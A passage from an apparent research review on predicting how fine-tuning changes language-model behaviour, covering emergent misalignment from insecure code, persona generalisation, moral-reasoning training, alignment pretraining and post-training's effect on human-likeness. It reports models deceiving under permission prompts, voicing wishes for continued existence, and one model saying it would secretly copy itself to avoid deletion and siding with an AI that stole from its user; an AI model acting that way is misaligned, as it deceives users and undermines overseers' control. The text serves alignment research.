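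The figure probably overstates how well the method predicts. Averaging over 20 prompts removes much of the noise that would affect a forecast for a single prompt, and the researchers report the layer that worked best for each combination, although many other layers gave similar results. But the distance is available before training, unlike the toxic persona feature. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports that the overlap between training and test prompts inside the original model could help explain how aligned its answers were after fine-tuning.

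A more serious limitation is that this distance depends only on the prompts. The insecure-code dataset and its secure control contain almost the same requests, so they would give almost the same distances, although only the insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Researchers can use the measure to predict where harmful behaviour will appear if training causes any, but someone still has to judge whether the training answers are harmful.

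### Evidence against a general evil persona

Li and colleagues also rewrote their training data in a different format, turning bad medical advice into a computer function that returned the same advice, and insecure code into an answer to somebody asking for help. The code versions caused 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average. If a model inferred character only from what the advice would do to people, the format should have mattered less. Few people would have forecast such a large difference, even though a faulty function is arguably further from a patient than a faulty answer is.

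Li and colleagues next compared the fine-tuned models with models they had simply told to be evil. Across four models trained on insecure code, distance and harm had an average correlation of −0.75. With an evil instruction, the average was −0.08, although the correlation was strongly negative in one model and strongly positive in another. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't turn the Assistant into a generally evil character.

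That conclusion follows if the character would be equally evil in every context. But the poisonous fish recipes showed that fine-tuning can produce malice that depends on the subject, and the persona selection model allows for this. A malicious character who appears mainly when a prompt resembles the training data would fit the correlation just as well. We could then use a prompt's distance from the training data to predict when the character appears, and human psychology to predict what he does.

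Researchers also disagree about whether misaligned models share a common internal representation of misalignment. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active whether the training data was code or advice. Li and colleagues calculated misalignment directions for an Olmo model. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, but the one for insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. The two groups used different models and methods, so both could be right about the models they studied, but a developer can't assume that one measure of "evil" will work for every dataset.

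The effects of meaningless changes to a prompt are hard to forecast by any method. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harm score could change by more than 50 points. No theory of character would predict this, and distance had correlations close to zero with the changes. A direction that the researchers fitted to the fine-tuned model's earlier answers did better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. But fitting it requires hundreds of scored answers from the fine-tuned model, so it can't be used to forecast the effects before training.

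### From one subject to another

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a regular relation without measuring activations. They trained models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and recorded how often the models gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They did the same for sycophancy.

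Plain percentages are awkward for this comparison because they bunch up near 0 and 100. The researchers therefore converted each rate with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into about 1 and 16 per cent into about −1. On this scale, the rates roughly follow a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

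Suppose fitting the equation to earlier models gives α = −1 and β = 0.5 for medicine and repairs. If a new model gives unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is −1 and the forecast for repairs is 16 per cent. If the medical rate is 84 per cent, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the forecast is 31 per cent.

The researchers varied the training settings for five models and, for each pair of subjects, fitted one line to the results from all five. R² was at least 0.9 in the 14 pairs they highlight. When they predicted results for a model left out of the fit, which is a harder test, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Some models differed considerably from the others. For example, when unsafe advice spread from extreme sports to medicine, the slope β was 0.16 for OLMo 3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the rest.

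A shared line may explain some of the large differences in how strongly the same data affects different models. A model that barely learns the trained behaviour will show little of it elsewhere, even if it generalises as other models do. But the new subjects here were other kinds of advice, and a line for unsafe repairs doesn't necessarily predict answers such as inviting Nazis to dinner.

Changing the usual training settings mostly moved models along the same line relating how much bad behaviour they learned to how much it spread, so they spread it less only if they had also learned it less. For medicine and repairs, changing which layers could learn changed the slope of that line, which was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. The examples were the same in both cases, so a forecast based on the character they suggest would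 also have been the same. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behaviour was about as common on new subjects as on the trained one. Nobody predicted this contrast beforehand, though it could be explained afterwards by supposing that flattery is a general habit while recklessness is limited to some subjects.

### Characters that blur together

All trait-based forecasts assume that a model can still represent distinct characters after fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training damages this ability. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19 per cent of the time before it was trained on insecure code, and 73 per cent of the time afterwards. Its answers also became less stable when the researchers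 repeated a question to the same character.

Training on secure code had some of the same effects, with extreme ratings rising to 48 per cent, so fine-tuning of any kind seems to cause part of them. Measurements inside a Qwen model gave weaker support. After harmful training, the activations for different characters varied in fewer independent directions, but the change was clear only in the last few layers, and each dataset had only one training run.

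When answering without a role, most models trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness as very important. The original models rated both much lower when they played toxic characters. This difference is harder to reconcile with a simple change of character, but it doesn't rule out a malicious Assistant, because a hypocrite would also claim to value fairness. If the model has partly lost the ability to keep characters apart, though, its behaviour may not match any single character closely enough to help a forecaster.

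### Whether the forecasts compete

The methods disagree less than their advocates suggest, partly because they answer different questions.

| Basis of the forecast | What the forecaster needs | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| An onlooker's judgement | The training examples | Which other behaviours will appear |
| Distance | The original model and the training prompts | Which prompts will get the most harmful answers |
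| Toxic persona feature | The fine-tuned model's activations | Whether the model is becoming misaligned |
| Probit line | Results from earlier models, and the new model's behaviour on the trained subject | How often the behaviour will appear on another subject |

Predictions from inside the network and predictions from human psychology could also overlap. A network learns which things belong together from human text, which reflects people's own ideas of what belongs together. If two prompts are close inside the network because people ask them in similar situations, the distance between them may be a precise measurement of something an ordinary person could judge roughly. The Assistant Axis results suggest that pre-training organises roles in a way that people recognise.

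Li and colleagues provide some evidence of such an overlap. They had a language model rate how much freedom each test prompt gave the person answering. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, prompts that allowed more freedom tended to be closer to the training data. A forecaster who knew nothing about activations could therefore have guessed that open requests for advice would get worse answers than requests to translate a sentence. The same reasoning would not have worked for insecure code, where distance still predicted harm but had no such relation to freedom.

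What people judge similar and what the network represents as similar can't overlap completely. People see a question as the same when a few stray characters follow it, and bad medical advice as the same when it appears in a function, but both changes had a large effect on the models' behaviour. To measure the overlap, researchers could ask people to rate how alike the training and test prompts are, then check whether distance in the network still improves the forecast after accounting for those ratings. Li and colleagues did not collect such ratings, so psychology and distance may succeed on mostly the same prompts.

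## Predictions from moral upbringing and self-image

AI researchers have begun to borrow ideas from parents, teachers and psychologists about how people become good. They have taught models to reason about ethics at a higher level, trained them on religious beliefs, exposed them to descriptions of well-behaved AIs and changed what the models say about themselves. Each attempt implies a forecast of how the model's conduct will change. Unlike forecasts based on distances measured inside a network, these forecasts draw on views about how people become good.

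Children and language models learn differently, which is a problem for all these forecasts. A child forms her values over years of acting and living with the results. If she takes a toy, the other child may cry and refuse to play with her, and an adult may make her give it back. In fine-tuning, people choose the examples, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that it may never have given before and whose effects it never experiences. Reinforcement learning is closer to a child's experience, but the only consequence is a score that developers designed. Children also have innate drives that a text predictor lacks. So even when a method borrowed from child-rearing works on a model, it may work for a different reason.

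### Kohlberg's stages

The best-known theory of how moral reasoning develops comes from the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. From the 1950s he put dilemmas to boys in Chicago. The most famous concerns Heinz, whose wife is dying and who can't afford the drug that might save her. Kohlberg cared less about whether a boy thought Heinz should steal the drug than about his reasons, which he sorted into six stages:

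1. Avoiding punishment: Heinz would go to prison.
2. Self-interest and exchange: Heinz needs his wife, and she would do the same for him.
3. Approval: a good husband would do it.
4. Law and order: society would fall apart if everyone stole.
5. Social contract: laws exist to protect people, and this one is failing to.
6. Universal principles: a life matters more than property, whoever is dying.

On this theory people climb the stages in order, without skipping any, and learn most from reasoning one stage above their own.

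The theory's standing in psychology is mixed. When Kohlberg's group followed the boys into adulthood, most moved up through the stages in order, but few got beyond stage 4. The group eventually dropped stage 6 from its scoring manual because almost nobody reached it. John Snarey reviewed studies from 27 countries in 1985 and found the first four stages nearly everywhere, but the higher ones mainly in urban, middle-class samples. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that the scheme undervalues reasoning about care, and Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reach a moral verdict by intuition and find reasons for it afterwards. A developer would mostly want to know whether better reasoning leads to better behaviour, and Augusto Blasi's 1980 review found a link in most studies, though usually not a strong one.

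Endo's *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* trains models directly on stage 6. GPT-4o wrote 50 dilemmas and a stage 6 answer to each, and experts checked them. Endo fine-tuned each model on these answers, then trained it to prefer them to its own earlier answers. Two experts scored the trained models' answers to 20 new dilemmas. Endo also tested conduct with 40 prompts that gave the model a persona with permission to deceive, for instance to preserve itself or gain power. An answer counted as deceptive if the model went along with the prompt.

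| Model | Stage before | Stage after | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 4.7 | 6.0 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, in English | 4.9 | 6.0 | 22.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.1 | 5.6 | 87.5% |
| Llama 3 3B | 5.0 | 5.8 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.8 | 5.7 | 37.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4.5 | 5.8 | 50.0% |

Every model started out with moral reasoning above the level of most adults. In a person this would be a sign of long moral development, but a model can learn to reason this way from text written by people who do. After training, the models' moral reasoning was at almost the same high level, but their deception rates differed greatly.

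GPT-4o's deceptive answers fell from 25 to 5 in Japanese and from 18 to 9 in English. The Llama models still deceived in most cases. Deceptive answers rose from 9 to 15 in the larger Qwen model and from 16 to 20 in the smaller one. Endo concludes that the Qwen models learned to use ethical language to justify deception, but the rise is weak evidence for this because it could easily be chance (p = 0.22 for the larger model). The example Endo quotes is also rather mild. When asked how to maximise its power, the larger model proposed building on universal ethical principles and working with humans.

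Differences in how the models were trained may explain their different results better than moral growth does. Endo trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, which may adjust all the parameters, but trained the others by adding a small set of new ones. GPT-4o also learned from answers it had written itself. The experiment doesn't test Kohlberg's theory of development, because Endo didn't compare training on stage 6 answers with training on equally careful answers of another kind, or with training that moved up one stage at a time. The paper should also be read with some caution because one item in its reference list carries the note "Plausible entry constructed based on the user's text", apparently left over from an AI writing tool.

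Blasi's review would have given a developer reason not to treat good moral reasoning as proof of good conduct, but it would not have helped them predict that GPT-4o would improve and Llama would not.

### From belief to refusal

We expect people to act on their sincere beliefs. Someone who thinks an act is gravely wrong shouldn't need to be taught separately to refuse to help with it. *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training* (1a3orn, 2025) tested whether this is true of language models.

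1a3orn trained a base model with 12 billion parameters to be Catholic. Ordinary morality would have been a poor test, because pre-training text now includes many conversations in which a chatbot declines to help with murder or bombs, and the model could have copied those. Of the 6,000 training examples, 45 per cent were ordinary questions and answers, and another 45 per cent were answers by a convinced Catholic to questions such as why God created the world. None of the Catholic answers refused a request. The last 10 per cent contained refusals, but only for reasons unrelated to morals, such as that the question was gibberish or asked for the capital of Venus.

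The model then refused about 80 per cent of some 40 requests that offend Catholic teaching, such as one for arguments in favour of abortion. It refused only 8 per cent of 40 requests that 1a3orn had meant to be unrelated, though one of those asked for a defence of communism, which the Church has condemned.

Without the 10 per cent of non-moral refusals, the model refused only about 17 per cent of the offending requests and evaded about another 17 per cent. It often said abortion was wrong and then supplied the requested arguments anyway. It is therefore too strong to say that the model refused on ethical grounds after learning only about ethics. Also, although the requests offended a doctrine, many would harm nobody.

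A comparison with a human learner would not have predicted this result. A devout person can decline to argue against her faith without first practising turning away gibberish. 1a3orn suggests that somebody who tries to answer even nonsense must be abnormally compliant, and so wouldn't refuse on principle either. That is a good inference for an onlooker to make, but there is a simpler possible explanation. If every training example answers the question, the rule "always answer" fits them all, just as shape and colour both fitted the red apples and green pears. Including a few refusals of any kind in the training data rules it out.

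Pre-training text must also contain many Catholics who refuse things for religious reasons. 1a3orn therefore invented Gramenism, a religion of grass whose followers abhor single-species lawns and bread made from one grain. After training on about 12,000 examples, which again included non-moral refusals, the model refused about 60 per cent of requests that violated the religion's tenets. In one failure, it gave a recipe for single-grain bread and said the loaf honoured the unity of the grain.

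This is better evidence that a model can generalise from stated beliefs to matching behaviour, because it can't have seen a Gramenist refuse anything. It could still have learned from other religions that believers decline to help with what their faith forbids. Knowing how believers behave in text would then be enough for a useful forecast, whether or not the model had acquired a conscience. 1a3orn did not report how often a model trained on the non-moral refusals but not on the religion would refuse the same requests, so some of the refusals may have been unrelated to the religious training.

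### Four ethical constitutions

Emergent misalignment raises the question of whether good behaviour spreads from narrow training too. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested this with four written constitutions of ten articles each:

- The consequentialist constitution judges acts by their results.
- The deontological one forbids certain acts whatever their results.
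- The virtuous one, based on Aristotle's ethics, asks the AI to pursue excellence in reasoning and character.
- The subordinate one, based on Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave, asks the AI to leave its ultimate goals to humans.

The researchers began with a version of Mistral 7B that they had trained only to be helpful. Another model criticised its harmful answers using one constitution and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. Each training set had 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful examples. The rewritten answers covered many kinds of harm in the broad sets, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow sets.

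The original model gave harmful answers to 92.1 per cent of 240 test requests. Narrow training reduced the rate to between 9.5 and 35.8 per cent, and broad training reduced it to between 4.4 and 15.8 per cent. Narrow training also reduced harmful answers on subjects that the researchers had excluded from its data. Models trained only on harassment gave harmful answers to between 32 and 44 per cent of the requests about chemical and biological dangers, down from 98 per cent.

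Good behaviour did spread, but this alone is weak evidence of moral character. Under all four constitutions, including the one that prescribes obedience, the models learned from hundreds of examples of handling a bad request safely. They could have picked up a general habit of refusing without acquiring any ethical outlook.

Del Pinal and colleagues anticipated this and asked the models about 360 statements of ethical belief, such as "I have a duty to follow certain moral rules". The table shows how often each model agreed with the outlook its own constitution should have produced.

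| Constitution and expected outlook | Before | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist: utilitarian | 61% | 82% | 84% | 75% |
| Deontological: duty-based | 63% | 63% | 96% | 94% |
| Virtuous: virtue ethics | 93% | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| Subordinate: defers to authority | 57% | 33% | 68% | 63% |

A model might simply agree with everything more often after training. The researchers therefore also calculated

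V = Δ(own outlook) − average Δ(the other three outlooks)

where Δ is the change in agreement in percentage points. After consequentialist training on harassment, agreement rose by 23 points for utilitarian statements and fell by 31, 17 and 18.3 points for the others. The average of those three falls is 22.1, so V is 23 + 22.1, or about 45. In the narrow models V was between 23 and 45 for the consequentialist and deontological constitutions, but between −3 and 9 for the other two. The original model already agreed with nearly every statement of virtue ethics, so it had little room to change. The broad subordinate model hedged so much that its low score for deference is hard to interpret.

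The expected outlook therefore appeared clearly in two of the four cases. An onlooker could have predicted both, but so could someone who looked only at the vocabulary. Asked about virtue, the deontological model trained on harassment mentioned "the inviolable moral standing of persons", a phrase taken almost word for word from its constitution. The rewritten answers had apparently passed on the theory's language along with the refusals, and a model that talks about inviolable duties will naturally agree with more statements about duty.

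The deontological results are also surprising, because broad training left agreement with duty-based statements unchanged while both kinds of narrow training raised it by more than 30 points. Someone who had seen a dutiful character deal with many kinds of temptation should be more confident of its outlook than someone who had only seen it decline to harass people. Agreeing with a principle also doesn't guarantee acting on it, and the safety test couldn't show a difference in conduct between the outlooks, because all reasonable ethical theories recommend much the same answers to its requests.

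### Good and bad AIs in the training text

Children also learn by watching. In Albert Bandura's experiments of the early 1960s, young children who had seen an adult punch and kick an inflatable doll often did the same. Language models learn from a great deal of text in which AIs turn on their makers, and the corresponding worry is that they will imitate those AIs.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AIs made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about aligned AIs reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

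Because the researchers varied the text themselves, this is good evidence that descriptions of AIs affect how a model behaves, but not that the model treats those AIs as role models. Bandura's children imitated what they saw somebody do. A language model writing the Assistant's turns has to predict what an AI would say, and it can learn that from its training text. Tice and colleagues describe their result as self-fulfilling alignment, which fits this simpler account. A forecaster could have predicted the result without using child psychology, by expecting AIs to behave as their training text describes them.

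### Compassion from documents

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used synthetic documents to teach Llama 3.1 8B compassion for animals. The documents are written as institutional reports and policy papers. They state that considerate institutions get better results and that AI systems trained to be helpful naturally come to feel for other creatures, but never that anyone ought to care about animals. A parent might hesitate to teach kindness by pointing out its benefits, because rewarding children for drawing can reduce their interest in it (the overjustification effect).

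The researchers compared these documents with question-and-answer examples in which an assistant gives compassionate advice. They then fine-tuned both models on ordinary examples unrelated to animals. To produce the scores, another model graded answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
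| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document model scored far higher at first, but the comparison was uneven because it learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the other model's 0.19 million. The document model's advantage had almost disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary examples. Both scores also rose between the second and third rows, although none of the new data concerned animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the format of the examples caused this rise. If so, the test partly measures how well a model answers questions.

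The spread of compassion from animals to people is more impressive. The documents never mentioned humans, yet models trained on them showed more compassion for humans than models trained on similar documents about urban density, and ordinary fine-tuning did not remove the difference. An onlooker would have expected this from a compassionate character, but so would someone who had noticed that concern for animals and concern for people often occur in the same texts.

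In another experiment, documents that attributed compassion to AI systems had more effect than documents that praised compassion without mentioning AI. We would expect this result if fine-tuning had attached a trait to the words "AI assistant", although it also resembles the way children may copy people they identify with.

Many parents believe that the values a child learns first last longest. The evidence on whether this holds for language models conflicts. The effects that Tice and colleagues produced during pre-training survived later training better than the compassion that Brazilek and Tidmarsh taught to a model that was already an assistant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order may matter. However, their experiment on mentioning AI started from a base model, and ordinary fine-tuning on examples greatly reduced compassion there too, though reinforcement learning did not. The amount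 of training text could explain the conflict just as well as how early the training took place.

### Claiming to be conscious

People's beliefs about themselves can change their behaviour. In a 1975 study by Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen, schoolchildren whose teachers kept telling them they were tidy dropped less litter than children whose teachers told them they ought to be tidy. By analogy, changing an assistant's self-image should change its behaviour.

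*Consciousness Cluster* reports that after researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to say that it is conscious, the model developed other preferences, including wishes for autonomy, privacy and continued existence. It still seemed cooperative. Other models shifted in the same directions, but less. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 had similar preferences without this fine-tuning, and said they were unsure whether they were conscious.

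James Chua, who worked on *Consciousness Cluster*, warns anyone repeating the study not to let the training answers mention anger about shutdown, because that would tell the model which preferences to have. With that precaution, the result shows a narrow claim producing wider changes. But one reader thought the changes obvious. Most serious views connect consciousness with moral worth, and a being with moral worth can reasonably want privacy and not want to be used as a tool. A model could have learned this reasoning from philosophy essays.

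Another result supports the comparison with a reader. When the researchers prompted GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, to act as if it were conscious, its preferences mostly shifted in the same direction as after fine-tuning, and much further. The model must already have connected the claim of being conscious with those preferences, so fine-tuning only had to make the claim more probable. This is quite unlike how a child comes to see herself as tidy over weeks of praise.

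The training answers themselves may also have affected the results. One critic thought they didn't sound like anything an AI would say, and suggested using answers written by GPT-4.1 under a suitable prompt. Chua agreed that more evidence on this would be useful. The concern is reasonable, since Dubiński and colleagues found that fine-tuning on wrong answers caused less misalignment when the model had written those answers itself.

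### A report on moral persons

An experiment from August 2026 changed a model's beliefs about AIs in general without specifying what it should conclude from them. It fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 6,903 synthetic documents in which a fictional research consortium finds, in 2027, that 11 advanced AI systems are moral persons whose interests their owners must respect. The fine-tuned model accepted this finding on most tests of how deeply a model holds a belief.

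Fine-tuning also changed how Qwen answered 50 questions about an AI that had taken money from its user because it resented degrading work. Qwen sided with the AI 38 per cent of the time, compared with almost never before. A prompt containing the same information had a stronger effect, as it did on the claims of consciousness.

The researcher then had another AI system hold long test conversations with Qwen in seven scenarios, up to five times each. In the scenario about AI welfare, Qwen called itself a moral person, although it was not one of the 11 systems in the story. In one conversation, it said it would secretly copy itself to another server to avoid deletion. It still said it would be wrong to disable the controls that let people shut it down.

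A person who became convinced that beings like her had rights would probably bring this up at work, especially if her employer were about to destroy a colleague. The fine-tuned Qwen mostly did not bring it up, and it behaved much as it had before fine-tuning in five workplace scenarios, including an imminent shutdown and another AI's complaint about unpaid work. The researcher learned little from the remaining scenario because the fine-tuned model kept making up the results of computer commands.

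The simplest explanation is that the model needed a cue, since it seldom mentioned moral persons unless something in the conversation resembled something in the documents, such as the year 2027 or the term "long-horizon", which the documents used for advanced AIs. People also sometimes fail to apply their beliefs, and a handful of conversations per scenario could miss a small change. But a forecast based on a person's self-image would have been wrong about most of the scenarios, which are the kind that developers worry about.

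### Essays about Putin

The most direct comparison with a classic human experiment tests for cognitive dissonance. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then measured its attitude towards him. Its attitude moved in the direction of the essay, and moved much further when the researchers made it appear that GPT-4o could choose which essay to write. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of a human self, but say they don't know how closely its behaviour reflects the mechanisms of attitude change in people.

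A published commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, rejects this interpretation. It points out that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can drastically change a model's answers, and that this can be explained without a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues respond to critics who call the results "context window effects", meaning that the model was reacting to the text it had been given. They deny claiming that GPT-4o is sentient and present new data that they believe refute the criticism.

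Whichever view of the self is right, the experiment did not involve fine-tuning, so it does not show whether training the model on such essays would change it in the way that writing them is supposed to change people.

Both results would also follow if GPT-4o inferred the author's views from the essay, as an onlooker might. After an essay praising Putin, a text predictor should predict that the author will rate him more highly, and more so if the author chose the subject. Readers of the essays about Castro likewise drew stronger conclusions about writers who had picked their own side. GPT-4o could have continued the conversation as the sort of author who would have written the essay, without any discomfort to reduce.

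Having a choice affected GPT-4o more than it affected the students in the 2024 replication, for whom it hardly mattered. The tasks differed, so this isn't a strict comparison. Still, a forecaster would have correctly predicted GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice from an old psychology textbook's account of dissonance, but not from the best recent evidence about people.

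## Whether further training makes models less human-like

The argument that models pick up human-like priors from human text is about pre-training, but nearly every assistant that companies release has also been through post-training. GPT-4o had been through it before it wrote its essays about Putin. Developers use post-training to get correct and helpful answers, which people often don't give, so it could remove much of what a model absorbed from human text. Human psychology might then predict how base models behave fairly well, but be rather bad at predicting the assistants people use.

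### Twenty-six million responses

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026) tested models on Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each entry is a transcript of what one participant read and did during a session. In one transcript, the participant had to press E if a compound word exists in English and R if it doesn't. They correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" and E for "bloodshed", but wrongly pressed R for "seaplane".

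The researchers gave each model the transcript up to a participant's response and calculated −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that response. Pre-training lowers the same quantity for the next token. A model that gave R a probability of 0.1 for "seaplane" would score 2.3 on that response, and one that gave it 0.8 would score 0.22. Lower scores are better, and to score well a model has to predict people's mistakes as well as their correct answers. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.21. Higher probabilities were hard to reach because in some tasks people could answer with any word they liked.

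Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with post-trained versions of the same models, and the base model did better in almost every case. The average gap was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These gaps, given as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores), are small. If the scores followed bell curves, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the post-trained model was worse than a random one from the base model about 53 per cent of the time.

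The gap between instruction-trained models and their base models has grown, though, from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the newest instruction-trained models are worse at it than older ones.

A post-trained model could score badly just by being too confident. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has a worse loss of 1.39, although both correctly rate A as the more popular choice. Overconfidence alone would not change how often a model's top choice matches people's most likely response. In the experiments with a fixed set of options, post-trained models matched it less often than base models did, so post-training had also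 changed which response the models rated most likely.

The gap appeared in every area of psychology the researchers examined, and was largest in language and reasoning. They suggest this is because base models are models of human language, and training a model to reason correctly overwrites the shortcuts and biases it learned from people.

Many researchers try to make a model more human-like by telling it whom to imitate. Binz and colleagues put an invented interview before each transcript, with details such as the participant's age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The benefit was negligible, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02, and was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. One possible reason is that the transcript already contained the participant's earlier responses, which may predict how someone will play a gambling game better than their age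 does. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to forecast an individual's behaviour from a short description.

Post-training doesn't have to make models worse at predicting people. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller collection of the same kind, predicted people better on tasks it had not been trained on, with an average d of 0.28. The effect seems to depend on what developers train a model to do, and they seldom train assistants to make the mistakes people make.

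### Where post-training helps

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found that the effect of post-training depends on the situation. The study used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict 10,050 decisions in multi-round games. In one game, a buyer repeatedly decides whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, even of bad products. In another, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or to gain at the other's expense.

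For each pair, the researchers checked which model's predictions correlated better with what people did. After they excluded cases where the predictions were unusable or both models did badly, the base model won 213 comparisons and the post-trained model won 22. Base models still won about five times as often when both models received identical text, so the format of the prompt doesn't explain the result. In two of the games, the researchers also told the models to predict what a human would do, and the base models won 105 comparisons to 3.

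Post-trained models predicted choices better when there was no history to consider. They won about four times as often on single-round games and about twice as often on choices between two lotteries, and they also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes a model's predictions towards what people ought to do. In simple games people often do roughly that, but after a few rounds they start to bear grudges, return favours and test each other.

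The two studies seem to disagree about lotteries, since Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every area, including risky choice. The scoring may explain some of the disagreement, because an overconfident model scores badly on −log p, but its predictions can still correlate well with how often people choose each lottery. Shapira and colleagues' count of wins also doesn't show how large the differences were.

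### Predicting people and resembling one

None of this refutes the persona selection model, which says that post-training makes one particular character, the Assistant, more probable. The Assistant is supposed to be careful and well informed, so it would know that "seaplane" is a word. A test that rewards a model for expecting somebody to get this wrong is weak evidence about whether the Assistant resembles a person. Post-training may make a model worse at imitating people in general without making the Assistant less human-like.

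The results count against a stricter version of the idea, in which post-training changes only the model's predictions about the Assistant. If that were right, a model should predict everybody else as well as it did before. In the main Psych-201 test, the researchers left out the formatting that marks a dialogue with an assistant, because including it made the predictions worse. The models were therefore continuing a document about somebody else, and post-training still reduced their accuracy. Perhaps post-training also gives some of the Assistant's good sense to the other people a model writes about. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model's errors lean towards what the Assistant would choose in the same experiment.

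Psych-201 shows how well finished models predict human choices, which is different from whether they change as people do. A model that has become worse at predicting people might still generalise from fine-tuning as it did before. GPT-4o had already been through post-training when fine-tuning on insecure code made it malicious, so post-training evidently doesn't prevent narrow training from changing a model's conduct broadly.

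### Which potion to brew

A fairer test of the Assistant lets it make its own choices. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur in a game about alchemy. In each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, an ordered list of two or four ingredients. Players were then tested on all six recipes. They hadn't known about the test and earned nothing extra for learning more recipes, so what they learned depended mostly on which potions they preferred to try.

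In the potion-brewing game, people correctly brewed the potion they had chosen 40 per cent of the time, and they scored 64 per cent when the test covered the same potions. They tended to work out one recipe after another and then rehearse them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 got more potions right than people during the game but scored lower in the test, because they had largely repeated recipes that already worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people in how often it chose easy potions and how often it repeated its last potion, and its test score was almost perfect.

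Each model played 50 times, and its games were much more alike than those of different people. This is consistent with the persona selection model, since 50 games by one character should look alike. But the models' games differed more from those of the most similar person than people's games differed from each other. This is harder for the theory to explain, because if the Assistant were a human-like character, we would expect somebody to play roughly as it does. A defender could reply that 175 participants may not include anyone so tireless and eager to succeed, and that somebody who saw the game as a job would sensibly keep making the potion they knew. The reply is plausible, but few people would have predicted this behaviour before seeing how GPT-5 played.

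Some of the differences may have little to do with goals. Claude's score rose substantially when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the rules the same, but not when they used nonsense words. The study included no base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the differences.

Centaur also played the alchemy game unlike people, even though it predicts their choices better than ordinary models do. In Psych-201, the model sees a real participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, so its mistakes don't affect what follows. In the alchemy game, its own choices affect later turns, and small departures from human behaviour can add up over 144 turns. This matters to developers because a deployed assistant also acts on the results of its own earlier decisions.

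### Fewer kinds of people

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) asked in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* whether a model can represent a population whose members think differently. In the human study they built on, people picked a colour for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and later picked again. Two people might disagree about "obligation" because they associate it with different colours, or because both are guessing. Asking twice separates these cases, because if people differ from each other more than from their own earlier answers, they have different associations.

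The researchers calculated, for each word,

d = average of |I − P| / √2

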